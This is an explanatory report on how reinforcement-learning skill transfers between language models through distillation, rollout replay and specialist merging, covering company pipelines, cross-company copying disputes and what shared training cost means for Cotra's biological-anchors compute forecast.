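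In Park and colleagues' comparison, Yu and colleagues' method beat direct RL on two tasks and tied on the third, which partly fills the gap in Yu and colleagues' own paper. Feng and colleagues' method did worse than direct RL on all three. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and both methods are sensitive to them, so better tuning might change the order.

Park and colleagues' own method keeps RL on the large model and uses the small one to speed it up. At each token, it splits the RL update $g$ into a part along the direction $d$ in which RL moved the small model and a part at right angles to it, and enlarges only the part along $d$:

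$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, that part grows by half. The reward still determines the direction in which the model changes. If RL on the large model favours something that the small model's RL discouraged, the method strengthens that too, so the small model's ability doesn't limit the large model's. In one test, a half-trained teacher solved 29% of logic puzzles, and the resulting student solved about 88%.

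The method reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than RL alone, but each update needs a full set of attempts from the large model. Some of those attempts must succeed, since there is otherwise no RL update to enlarge. If only one large model is trained, the small teacher's RL run could use up most of the saving. The method makes more sense when several large models share one small teacher, or when the teacher already exists.

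Another approach does not train the large model. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds the difference between a small model's logits before and after RL to the large model's logits as the large model generates each token. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) does much the same. The *RAST* test is useful because RL-trained versions of the same Qwen2.5 base models existed at every size.

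| 32B model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.6% | 33.1% | 3.3% |
| With the change from a 1.5B model | 73.7% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
| With the change from a 7B model | 79.0% | 41.7% | 16.4% |
| With the change from a 14B model | 80.7% | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| After its own RL | 81.3% | 44.9% | 27.6% |

Transferring the changes from a 14B model's RL delivered nearly all of the gain on the easier problems but only about 60% of it on the AIME. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the 32B base model would have picked the same token as its RL-trained version at more than 95% of positions. RL changed only a few choices, such as when to check a step or try another route, which may be why a small model's changes work on a larger one. The method slows generation because three models have to run for every token.

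### How the gain falls with the size gap

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes by RL on school and competition mathematics and used each as a teacher for students of all five sizes. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. The table shows how many points the 14B student gained from each teacher, with ordinary on-policy distillation and with a version that transfers only the change RL made to the teacher.

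| Teacher size | Ordinary distillation | RL change only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 1.5B | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 3B | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| 7B | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| 14B | 14.5 | 14.6 |

At all five sizes, distilling from a teacher of the student's own size came within half a point of RL, so the bottom row reasonably approximates RL on the 14B model. A 7B teacher gave the 14B student about 85% of that row's gain, and a 0.5B teacher gave it between a third and a half. RL on the student beat every version with a smaller teacher. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend the approach as a way to share one expert across a model family, not as a way to beat RL.

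The student's result depends on more than the size gap. The 7B student reached 77.5% with a 1.5B teacher from the end of its RL run and 73.8% with a 3B teacher from early in its run, although the two teachers had similar scores (63.6% and 66.0%). A teacher seems to be useful for what RL taught it, and a larger model can reach the same score with less RL.

Training only the smallest model with RL and then having each size teach the next did not improve on direct teaching. A 14B student at the end of such a chain peaked at 76.8%, compared with 77.7% when the 0.5B expert taught it directly. The intermediate teachers scored higher than the 0.5B expert, but they had no RL training of their own to pass on. Burns and colleagues, however, had found that such chains helped on chess puzzles. If Bao and colleagues' result holds more widely, developers can't expect the skill from one RL run to build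 up as they pass it through successively larger models.

Fine-tuning on a smaller model's traces is a poor way to pass skill to a larger model when the smaller model scores lower. One round of fine-tuning on the 0.5B expert's traces lowered the 14B model's score by 32 points, to near the teacher's level. On-policy distillation afterwards didn't recover the loss, and the student's best score was 19.4 points lower than without the traces. The method worked for Yu and colleagues because their teacher, though half the student's size, scored 32 points higher.

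These experiments used one run per pair, one model family and answers of at most 2,048 tokens. The problems were mostly easy, and the 14B model already scored about 73% on them before RL. The smallest teachers also caused scores to decline after the peak, so a developer would have to stop training at the right moment to get the scores in the table.

### Replaying saved attempts

An RL run produces millions of attempts, which developers usually discard. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, kept them to see how much of the skill they hold. The team ran RL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1,000 steps of 4,096 attempts each, then took a fresh copy of the base model and trained it on the saved attempts:

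1. Take the batches in the order in which the model wrote them.
2. Make one supervised update on each batch, using right and wrong attempts alike and no rewards.
3. Test the copy at regular intervals and compare it with the original run.

The copy followed the original's learning curve on four benchmarks, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The method works because each batch comes from a slightly better model than the one before, and training on the batch raises the copy to that model's level. When the batches were used in reverse order, the copy's MATH-500 score rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it trained on older attempts.

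Repeating the original RL updates on the saved attempts left accuracy near zero by step 100. RL makes below-average attempts less probable, which is safe while a model is learning from its own attempts. But once the copy has drifted from the original, lowering the probability of those attempts makes it drift further. Corrections for the drift delayed the failure but didn't prevent it.

Repeated training on the final batch alone, 4,096 attempts or 0.1% of the total, brought the copy within one point of the RL model on mathematics and on logic puzzles. On the puzzles, the base model had started 72 points behind. A weaker 360-million-parameter model needed the last 50 batches. This is some of the clearest evidence that RL uses most of its compute to find good behaviour, since learning that behaviour afterwards took so little. A developer that already has the RL-trained model gains nothing from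 rebuilding it, so the practical value depends on how much the attempts can improve other models.

Sheng and colleagues tested one such transfer, from the 1.7B model to Qwen3-0.6B-Base. They trained one student on all the saved attempts, one on only the final batch, and one on fresh traces from the finished model, which is ordinary trace distillation. The three students scored similarly on MATH-500 and Minerva, another set of mathematics problems. On two harder tests, the final-batch student fell behind when each model had many tries per problem, while the student trained on all the saved attempts matched or beat ordinary distillation on one of the tests. Training on the saved attempts therefore brings $C_{traces}$ close to zero. Mistral had already reduced $C_{traces}$ by reusing attempts from its RL run.

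Attempts from separate runs also combine well. One copy trained on the final batches from a mathematics specialist and a logic specialist scored 46.4% on mathematics, the same as the mathematics specialist, and 68.3% on logic puzzles, compared with 69.7% for the logic specialist.

The transfer was from a larger model to a smaller one, so it doesn't show that old attempts can train a larger or newer model. Bao and colleagues' results suggest they can when the new base model starts below the level the old model reached after RL, as it usually does. The old attempts should then lift it to about that level, but they would hold back a model that is already better. Surpassing the old model would still take RL, though from a better starting point, much as R1's run started from R1-Zero's traces.

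### What a test at frontier scale would need

The largest student that any of these teams trained had 14 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used what an 8B model had learned through RL to raise a 70B Llama model's MATH-500 score from 26.2% to 33.1% without training the larger model, but they had no RL-trained 70B model for comparison. R1 has 671 billion parameters, at least 40 times as many as any of the small teachers here. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, even a 28-fold gap in size eliminated more than half of the gain.

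A bigger obstacle is that the small model has to learn the skill first. DeepSeek's early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models failed to do this on the AIME. If a small model almost never succeeds at a task, its RL run produces no change worth transferring. This matters because developers most want help with the hardest tasks. The experiments mostly avoid the problem by using tasks that a model with 4 billion parameters or fewer can learn.

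A convincing test would use tasks that the large base model can't already do in another mode, and that a small model can still learn by RL. It would run RL on the large model until its scores stop rising, because the two comparisons in which transfer beat RL ended training after a fixed number of steps. It would repeat both routes several times and report the compute each used, including the small model's run and any failed runs.

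The test should also use a newer base model, since developers most often need to replace an older generation. Feng and colleagues came closest to this. They transferred the skill that R1's 1.5B student, built on an older Qwen model, had learned through RL to Qwen3-4B, raising Qwen3-4B's 2024 AIME score from 72.5% to 77.6%. They report no result for RL on Qwen3-4B itself with its reasoning mode on, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the transfer achieved. The method also requires both models to share a vocabulary, which a new generation may not do.

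Long tasks remain almost untested. Park and colleagues trained a 7B model to use image tools over several turns, with a 3B teacher. RL on the 7B model averaged 64.4% during training and their method averaged 67.5%, but their method also ran RL on the 7B model, so it reduced the number of updates without avoiding the run. Software tasks that take an agent dozens of turns would be a harder and more relevant test, because generating the large model's own attempts takes the most compute there.

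## How developers use distillation, within and between companies

Several companies now publish training reports for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, far larger than any student in the transfer experiments. The reports contain few controlled comparisons, but they show which training steps a company repeated on a new model when it already had an older model to distill from.

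Many pipelines from 2026 distill multiple teachers into one student, whereas the cost formula assumes one teacher and many students. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, notes that such teachers are usually no bigger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, each of which the developer has trained further with RL in a single domain.

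### DeepSeek-V4's pipeline

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has the clearest account of this approach. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token. After pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens, DeepSeek went through these steps:

1. Copy the base model once for each domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or following instructions.
2. Fine-tune each copy on examples from its domain.
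3. Train each copy further by RL with the algorithm that trained R1, using rewards suited to the domain. For tasks that no program can check, the model itself grades the attempts against a written rubric, and RL trains its grading too.
4. Vary the length penalty and the context limit in RL, so that some specialists reason briefly and others at length.
5. Have a single student write attempts at questions from every domain, and train it to agree with the specialist for each question.

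The last step is on-policy distillation with more than ten teachers. The student minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives it.

DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, instead went through a final stage of RL on mixed domains. For V4, the company replaced that stage with distillation and kept the RL in step 3, with settings close to those of earlier models. It still has to run a separate RL stage for each specialist.

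DeepSeek also changed how the student learns from the teachers' scores. In the most common variant, the teacher scores only the token that the student wrote. Suppose the student gives "so" and "but" a probability of 50% each, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence between the two models is 0.51, but the common variant's estimate is −0.59 if the student writes "so" and +1.61 if it writes "but". The estimates average to 0.51, but each update is noisy, and DeepSeek blames the noise for unstable training. DeepSeek therefore compares the two models over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those scores would take too much space, so it saves the teacher's last internal state and recomputes the scores from that.

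Nvidia tried the same thing for its flagship model, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports no improvement, and worse results on some agent tasks. Nvidia suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities becomes unreliable in situations the teacher would never have reached on its own.

### Why companies train specialists separately

Nvidia first ran RL on a mixture of all domains, with 8,192 attempts in each step. It says that adding domains to the mixture leaves fewer attempts for each one and makes them harder to balance, so it then trained more than ten specialists and merged them into the student by distillation. It branched new specialists from the merged model and merged again. The second round raised SWE-bench Verified from 70.1% to 71.7% and lowered LiveCodeBench from 90.0% to 89.0%.

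Xiaomi found that improving one skill made others worse, so it trained specialists separately and distilled them into one model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters, distilled from specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The coding agent alone trained on about 120,000 environments. Distillation raised the student's score on the 2025 AIME from 89.3% to 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the best specialist, but a creative-writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. By default, Xiaomi adds ordinary RL rewards to the teachers' scores. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes these added rewards as a way to keep the student from being limited by any one teacher's ability. It also reports that Xiaomi again ran separate RL for each domain and merged the results for the next model in the series, MiMo-V2.5.

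*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai, a Chinese company, trains one model with RL on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. The model loses some of its earlier abilities in later stages. Z.ai restores these abilities at the end by using checkpoints saved after earlier stages as teachers, with questions from the same stages. Because a teacher scores every token, the student needs only one attempt per question, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage. Z.ai also doesn't have to train separate teachers.

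The practice has spread beyond these companies. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage, a South Korean company, merged twelve specialist models into a 250-billion-parameter model.

### Which costs companies paid again

The table compares the pipelines with the Qwen3 family, where distillation goes from large models to small ones. It also includes Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released four months after its flagship.

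| Model | RL on the new base model | Teachers for the final distillation | Post-training compute published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes, for each specialist | More than ten specialists | No |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Yes, for most specialists | Specialists by domain, and the student's own earlier version | No |
| GLM-5 | Yes, in three stages | Its own earlier checkpoints | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes, a general run and then most specialists | More than ten, over two rounds | Batch sizes, no total |
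| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Yes, a general run and then specialists | Six specialists | Step counts and batch sizes, no GPU-hours |
| Qwen3 family | On the large models | One larger Qwen3 model for each small one | 1,800 GPU-hours for one small model |

Every company already had an older model that had been through RL, and used it to help train the new one, but still ran RL again on its new large base model. Xiaomi used its own specialised checkpoints to write the responses in its fine-tuning data. Z.ai used its previous model, GLM-4.7, to choose RL problems, keeping those that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved. R1 got the same kind of head start from R1-Zero. None of the companies reports how much this saved.

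*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the size of the training stages. Nvidia first fine-tuned Super on traces from other companies' stronger models, using Moonshot's Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. It then trained Super further with RL.

| Stage | Steps | Attempts per step | Total attempts |
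|---|---|---|---|
| General RL run | 120 | 8,192 | 983,000 |
| Reasoning specialist | 80 | 4,096 | 328,000 |
| Vision-reasoning specialist | 134 | 4,096 | 549,000 |
| Video specialist | 60 | 2,048 | 123,000 |
| Merging, first stage | 30 | 512 | 15,000 |
| Merging, second stage | 40 | 1,024 | 41,000 |

The four RL rows add up to about 2 million attempts, 35 times as many as the merging took. The true ratio is higher, because Nvidia gives no step counts for the other three specialists, one of which trained on agent tasks where a single attempt could run for two hours. Attempts are only a rough measure of compute, since they differ in length and the merging also needed chips to run the teachers. Still, distillation seems to have used a small part of the total compute. The compute used to train the specialists also counts toward only one model, because each specialist was made for this student.

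A company can spread the cost of training over its small models, but some of those models still go through RL. Nvidia trained the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with fine-tuning followed by its own RL run, without using specialist models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model that learned from a larger one, Muse Spark, by on-policy distillation together with RL. Its developers found that the distillation stage consistently improved the results of later RL, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' experiments. Both companies therefore paid something like $c_{finish}$, the cost of a student's own RL run after distillation, while the Qwen team stopped at distillation.

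A company that reruns RL has judged it worth the money, but that doesn't prove the run was necessary. The company may have had other reasons for its choice of pipeline. Training separate specialist models lets teams work in parallel, as they did at Nvidia, and a launch date may leave no time to try a cheaper recipe. Companies also rarely publish ablations, tests that leave out one step and measure how much worse the result is. The most important ablation here would be to train a new base model on its predecessor's traces, distil from the predecessor, skip RL and compare the result with the full pipeline. Nvidia writes that time and resources kept it from systematically testing even smaller changes to its pipeline, such as giving teachers and student the same fine-tuning.

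### How much of the specialists' skill survives merging

Nvidia did measure how well merging works. The table shows the student's scores before and after both rounds, and how much of the gap to the specialist it closed. GDPval tests office work, BrowseComp tests difficult web searches, and IMOAnswerBench tests olympiad mathematics.

| Benchmark | Before merging | After merging | Specialist | Gap closed |
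|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The merged model kept most of what the agent specialists had learned but little of what the general reasoning specialist had. Nvidia had fine-tuned the reasoning specialist on an extra 40 billion tokens, largely traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that the student had not seen. Strauss and colleagues found that reverse KL transfers such unfamiliar skills slowly.

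A short round of fine-tuning on the specialists' own data before merging helped where the gap was mostly stylistic. It raised results from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp, but added only 0.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

**Specialists trained by RL or SFT.** If the training method didn't matter, a developer could skip RL and fine-tune its specialists on another model's traces. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters in *Train4Merge*, starting from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each of three domains, they trained one specialist by RL and one by SFT, picked checkpoints with similar scores, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the starting model.

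| Domain | Starting model | SFT teacher | Its student | RL teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating phone apps | 17.7% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| Geometry problems | 79.7% | 88.5% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 91.5% |
| Finding items on a screen | 65.2% | 68.2% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

The RL teachers produced the better student every time, even in the two domains where they scored lower than the SFT teachers. When three RL teachers or three SFT teachers trained a single student, the RL teachers again produced the better one, with an average score of 60.0% against 59.0%. Huang and colleagues found that RL had changed the teachers' parameters less than SFT had, and suggest that students learn more easily from a teacher that stays closer to the starting model.

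Most of these margins are under a point. The largest, on phone apps, is a difference of 15 successes in 351 attempts. The researchers chose each student's best checkpoint using the same scores they report, which may also explain why five of the six students beat their teachers.

Xiaomi's results are consistent with this, though. Its merged model closed 88% of the gap to the RL-trained coding specialist on SWE-bench Verified, but only 32% of the gap to the SFT-trained search specialist on BrowseComp. In a later paper, *MOPD* (2026), Xiaomi replaced its mathematics specialist with a stronger model from another family, Qwen3-235B. Training became unstable, and one version of the loss collapsed around step 18.

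These findings suggest why RL costs may recur. If merging works best with teachers that started from the same model as the student and changed little during RL, specialists trained from an older base model will make poor teachers for a new one, and the developer will have to train new specialists. Methods that transfer only the change RL made, like Yu and colleagues', might avoid this problem.

**Skills outside the training data.** In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubt that a merged model's scores on trained tasks reveal what it has lost. They started with a 100-million-parameter model that had learned arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. They trained a teacher further with RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, then distilled it into a student. The student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement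 on problems of those lengths, but 76–86% on problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

They then used Qwen3-8B as the student and trained specialists by RL on three mathematics datasets. On the easier benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, the students reached 97% of the specialists' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from. The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those problems, so distillation passed on part of the loss. Merging several specialists lost 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for RL on the same mixture of data. With a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B, the student came within a point of the teacher on the easier benchmarks but still ended 3 points below its own starting level on the harder ones.

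Combined skills also transferred badly. Merging a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student improved each skill separately, but on coding tasks that involve long documents, the student did no better than before training and worse than either teacher. Across three such combinations, the merged models scored 18–24% below the best teacher.

The starting model already scored about 79% on the hard competition problems, so narrow training could lower its score a lot. The researchers removed the loss by combining a stronger teacher with more varied training data. Companies train on far more varied data than these experiments used, so their models may lose less. But a developer that needs a skill to work across domains may also have to pay for training on combinations of domains, and ten domains make 45 pairs.

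### Copying between companies

Much distillation between companies is open and permitted. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models on traces from Chinese open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen. It removed search traces from one public dataset because their sources lacked a licence for commercial use. To train the Nemotron models this way, Nvidia paid for the traces but not for the teacher models' RL.

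The dispute is about closed models whose terms of use forbid such training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the US House of Representatives. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and the White House ordered agencies to help companies protect their models. American companies were divided. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter as part of a campaign against this aggressive stance.

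On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the unauthorised access. They say distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost.

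China rejected the advisory the next day (Associated Press, 2026). Its Commerce Ministry had already responded to an accusation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling American models. The ministry's statement, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and adds that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second point is true, as Nvidia's reports show, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because the makers of open models let anyone run them.

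If the accusation about Kimi K3 is right, some skill passed from an American model to a Chinese one, then back to an American one when Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on Kimi K3's traces.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that student models can learn a good deal from actions and short summaries, so hiding a model's reasoning traces limits this kind of copying but doesn't end it.

### How much copying explains

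The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while China's Commerce Ministry denies that the companies distilled American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls distillation "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, argues that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop and that a frontier model's traces offer a shortcut. None of these sources provides measurements to support its judgment.

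The alleged quantities are large enough to matter. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples that trained R1's students, though many may be single turns in longer tasks. If all of them were, they would make about 360,000 episodes at 44 turns each, the average per software repair for the open teacher in Kopiczko and colleagues' study. That is five times the pool that Shen and colleagues drew on. A few billion tokens is tiny beside the 33 trillion in DeepSeek-V4's pretraining, but s1 and LIMO showed that a thousand good traces can greatly improve a model that has already learned the subject.

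The training reports suggest that any copying supplements RL rather than replacing it. DeepSeek trained more than ten RL specialists for V4, and Z.ai ran three stages of RL for GLM-5. They would have had little reason to spend money on this if copied traces worked as well. Companies accused of copying have an incentive to leave it out of their reports, so the reports are stronger evidence of RL than of the absence of copying.

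A closed model can also save a competitor money without supplying any training text. For GLM-5's RL, Z.ai kept problems that its previous model almost never solved but stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could. Z.ai therefore knew that these hard problems were solvable before spending compute on them.

If the advisory is right that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and its base model, V3, R1's published cost leaves out part of the cost of developing its skill. DeepSeek would still have paid for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts itself.

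In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek estimates that its model trails the best closed models in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months, based on a comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The public benchmarks may favor DeepSeek because it chose them, and both DeepSeek and the closed-model developers have released newer models since. Copying would produce a lag of a few months, because a company has to wait for a model's release before copying it, but a capable company with less compute might trail by as much without copying.

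DeepSeek-V4 scored well below Gemini on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems (38.3% against 60.9%). In competitive programming it was slightly ahead, with a Codeforces rating of 3,206 against 3,168 for GPT-5.4 and 3,052 for Gemini. A student that only imitated these models would be unlikely to pass them, so DeepSeek's own RL probably accounts for at least its lead in competitive programming.

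## Forecasts: what shared training cost means for the first transformative model

Every company in the last section had an older or rival model to learn from, but forecasters usually want to know the cost of a model nobody has built yet. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model, roughly one that could make the economy grow ten times faster, then estimates when developers will be able to afford that much compute.

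### The biological anchors formula

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and $P$ is the number of parameters. $K$ and $\alpha$ describe how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size, so $KP^\alpha$ is the number of data points, each $H$ subjective seconds long.

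Cotra works through the example of a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She sets $H$ at an hour of play, $F$ at $10^{11}$ (between a bee's brain and a mouse's), $P$ at 3 billion, $K$ at 1,700 and $\alpha$ at 0.8:

$$3{,}600 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

At the prices she assumed for 2020, that is about $200 million.

For a transformative model, she centred her estimate of $F$ on $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and her estimate of $P$ on about $3 \times 10^{14}$. She was most uncertain about the horizon, so she made three separate estimates of it.

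| Horizon | Range of $H$ | Median $H$ | Median training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ |

(Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the start of the long range, but the one-year median and the equal widths she describes both imply 1.7 weeks.) The median compute rises ten-million-fold from top to bottom, and nearly all of that increase comes from the horizon.

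Cotra's long horizon comes from her view that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. Ordinary training is very inefficient: DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. She therefore expects developers to train models on learning itself. Evolution did this for animals, with feedback about once per generation, every few months or years.

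### How a teacher shortens the horizon

A student that learns from traces gets a correction at every token, so its $H$ is closer to a second than to the length of the task. If the rest of the formula is unchanged, cutting $H$ from a year to a second would reduce training compute by a factor of about 30 million. The reductions developers have measured relative to RL are much smaller, roughly 10 to 100 times, partly because none of their RL runs had horizons close to a year.

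That saving doesn't apply to the model whose cost Cotra was estimating. Her formula is for the first model that can do the work, so no earlier model with that ability exists to distill from. Distillation makes later models cheaper, but the first still costs the full $C_{teacher}$.

People can also act as teachers. A model that matched skilled people at most jobs might well be transformative, so imitating them could provide much of the ability needed. But few people write down the reasoning behind a year-long project, and a student that only imitates should end up near its teacher's level.

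Even if no teacher model exists for the whole job, the first model can have teachers for parts of it, which gives developers some ways to lower its training cost.

A developer can run RL on a small model and transfer the skill to a large one. In Cotra's formula, $F$ and $P$ shrink together, so RL compute is proportional to $P^{1.8}$, and a model a tenth of the size would need 1/63 of the compute. Feng and colleagues saved much less, because their small run took half as long as the large one. Under the formula, it would have taken a 16th as long. A small model is also least likely to learn the skills that matter here, the ones needed for work that no model can do yet.

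DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned from specialist models. A model that merges specialists this way could be the first with a full set of skills, even though it had a teacher for each skill. But the developer still has to run RL for every specialist, and merging doesn't shorten the horizon within a domain.

**Each generation of models produces training data for the next.** Suppose a reasoning model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. Its developer can remove the dead ends from the successful attempt and train the next model on what remains. If the next model then solves such problems in one or two attempts, it can use its compute on harder ones. On this view, a model like o1 may be worth more as a source of training data than as a product. Distillation usually means shrinking a model, but here the next model can be larger than the one that produced the data.

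Cotra described the same idea in 2020 and pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. AlphaZero searches many moves ahead, trains its network to predict what the search chose, and then searches again with the improved network, which turns a long-horizon problem into a series of short-horizon ones.

The method needs a reliable check on the results. The rules of chess determine who won, and tests can check a program, but nobody has a comparable check for a business plan. If another model judges the results, its errors pass to the next generation, and a longer search finds more wrong answers that look right.

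Long tasks also remain expensive unless skill carries over from short ones. Suppose each generation masters tasks twice as long as the last, starting at an hour. Reaching about a year takes 13 doublings, or 14 generations. If every generation needs the same number of episodes, the last costs as much as all the others together, and starting with short tasks saves nothing. If each generation needs half as many episodes as the one before, every generation costs the same, and the total is about 1/585 of the cost of running the first generation's number of episodes at a year each. Raoof and colleagues' agent improved at repairing whole projects after RL on 20-line functions, which is a small piece of evidence that skill does carry over.

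### If most training is pretraining

The $H$ in Cotra's formula is an average over all the data. Pretraining gives feedback at every token, so if nearly all of the data points are pretraining, the average stays short. Suppose a fraction $p$ of data points last a year (about 32 million seconds) and the rest last one second. Then

$$H \approx 1 + 32{,}000{,}000 \times p$$

If one data point in a million lasts a year, the average is 33 seconds, about the median of the short range. If one in a thousand does, the average is 8.9 hours, about the median of the medium range. So the forecast depends on how many long examples a model needs, which nobody has measured.

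Cotra describes three views of how much long-horizon training a model needs. The first is that pretraining builds most of what the model needs, and a little further training adds the rest. The second is that 1% or 10% of the model's data must come from long tasks, which would determine the average horizon. The third falls in between, with each longer timescale needing a fraction of the data left over from the shorter ones. Under this view, her average horizon is 15 minutes if 80% of the remaining data goes to each timescale in turn, and 4.4 years if 20% does.

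Recent evidence somewhat supports the pretraining view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The post includes the company's record of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pretraining is therefore improving quickly, but as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, so we can't tell from the trend how much long-horizon training a model needs afterwards.

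Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this more directly by comparing open models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as the open frontier did (confidence interval 35% to 75%), so training after pretraining seems to matter a great deal. However, some of this improvement may come from training on traces from stronger closed models, which a company at the frontier couldn't do.

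### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models had a short average horizon because they used so little RL. Toby Ord estimates that their total training cost was about 1.01 times that of the base model. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) reports that by July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, using ten times as much RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

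Ord estimates that RL scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, 100 times more thinking at test time raised AIME scores from about 20% to 80%. He concludes from the slope of the matching RL chart that the same gain would take 10,000 times more RL training. A jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more. If so, the first transformative model could be extremely expensive to train by RL alone.

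Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, questions these figures in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) because the slopes come from few data points and a better algorithm can change them. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method had more than twice the slope of the kind of RL that trained R1, though at far smaller scale. Ord also wrote when pretraining progress seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's perplexity data shows that it has since sped up.

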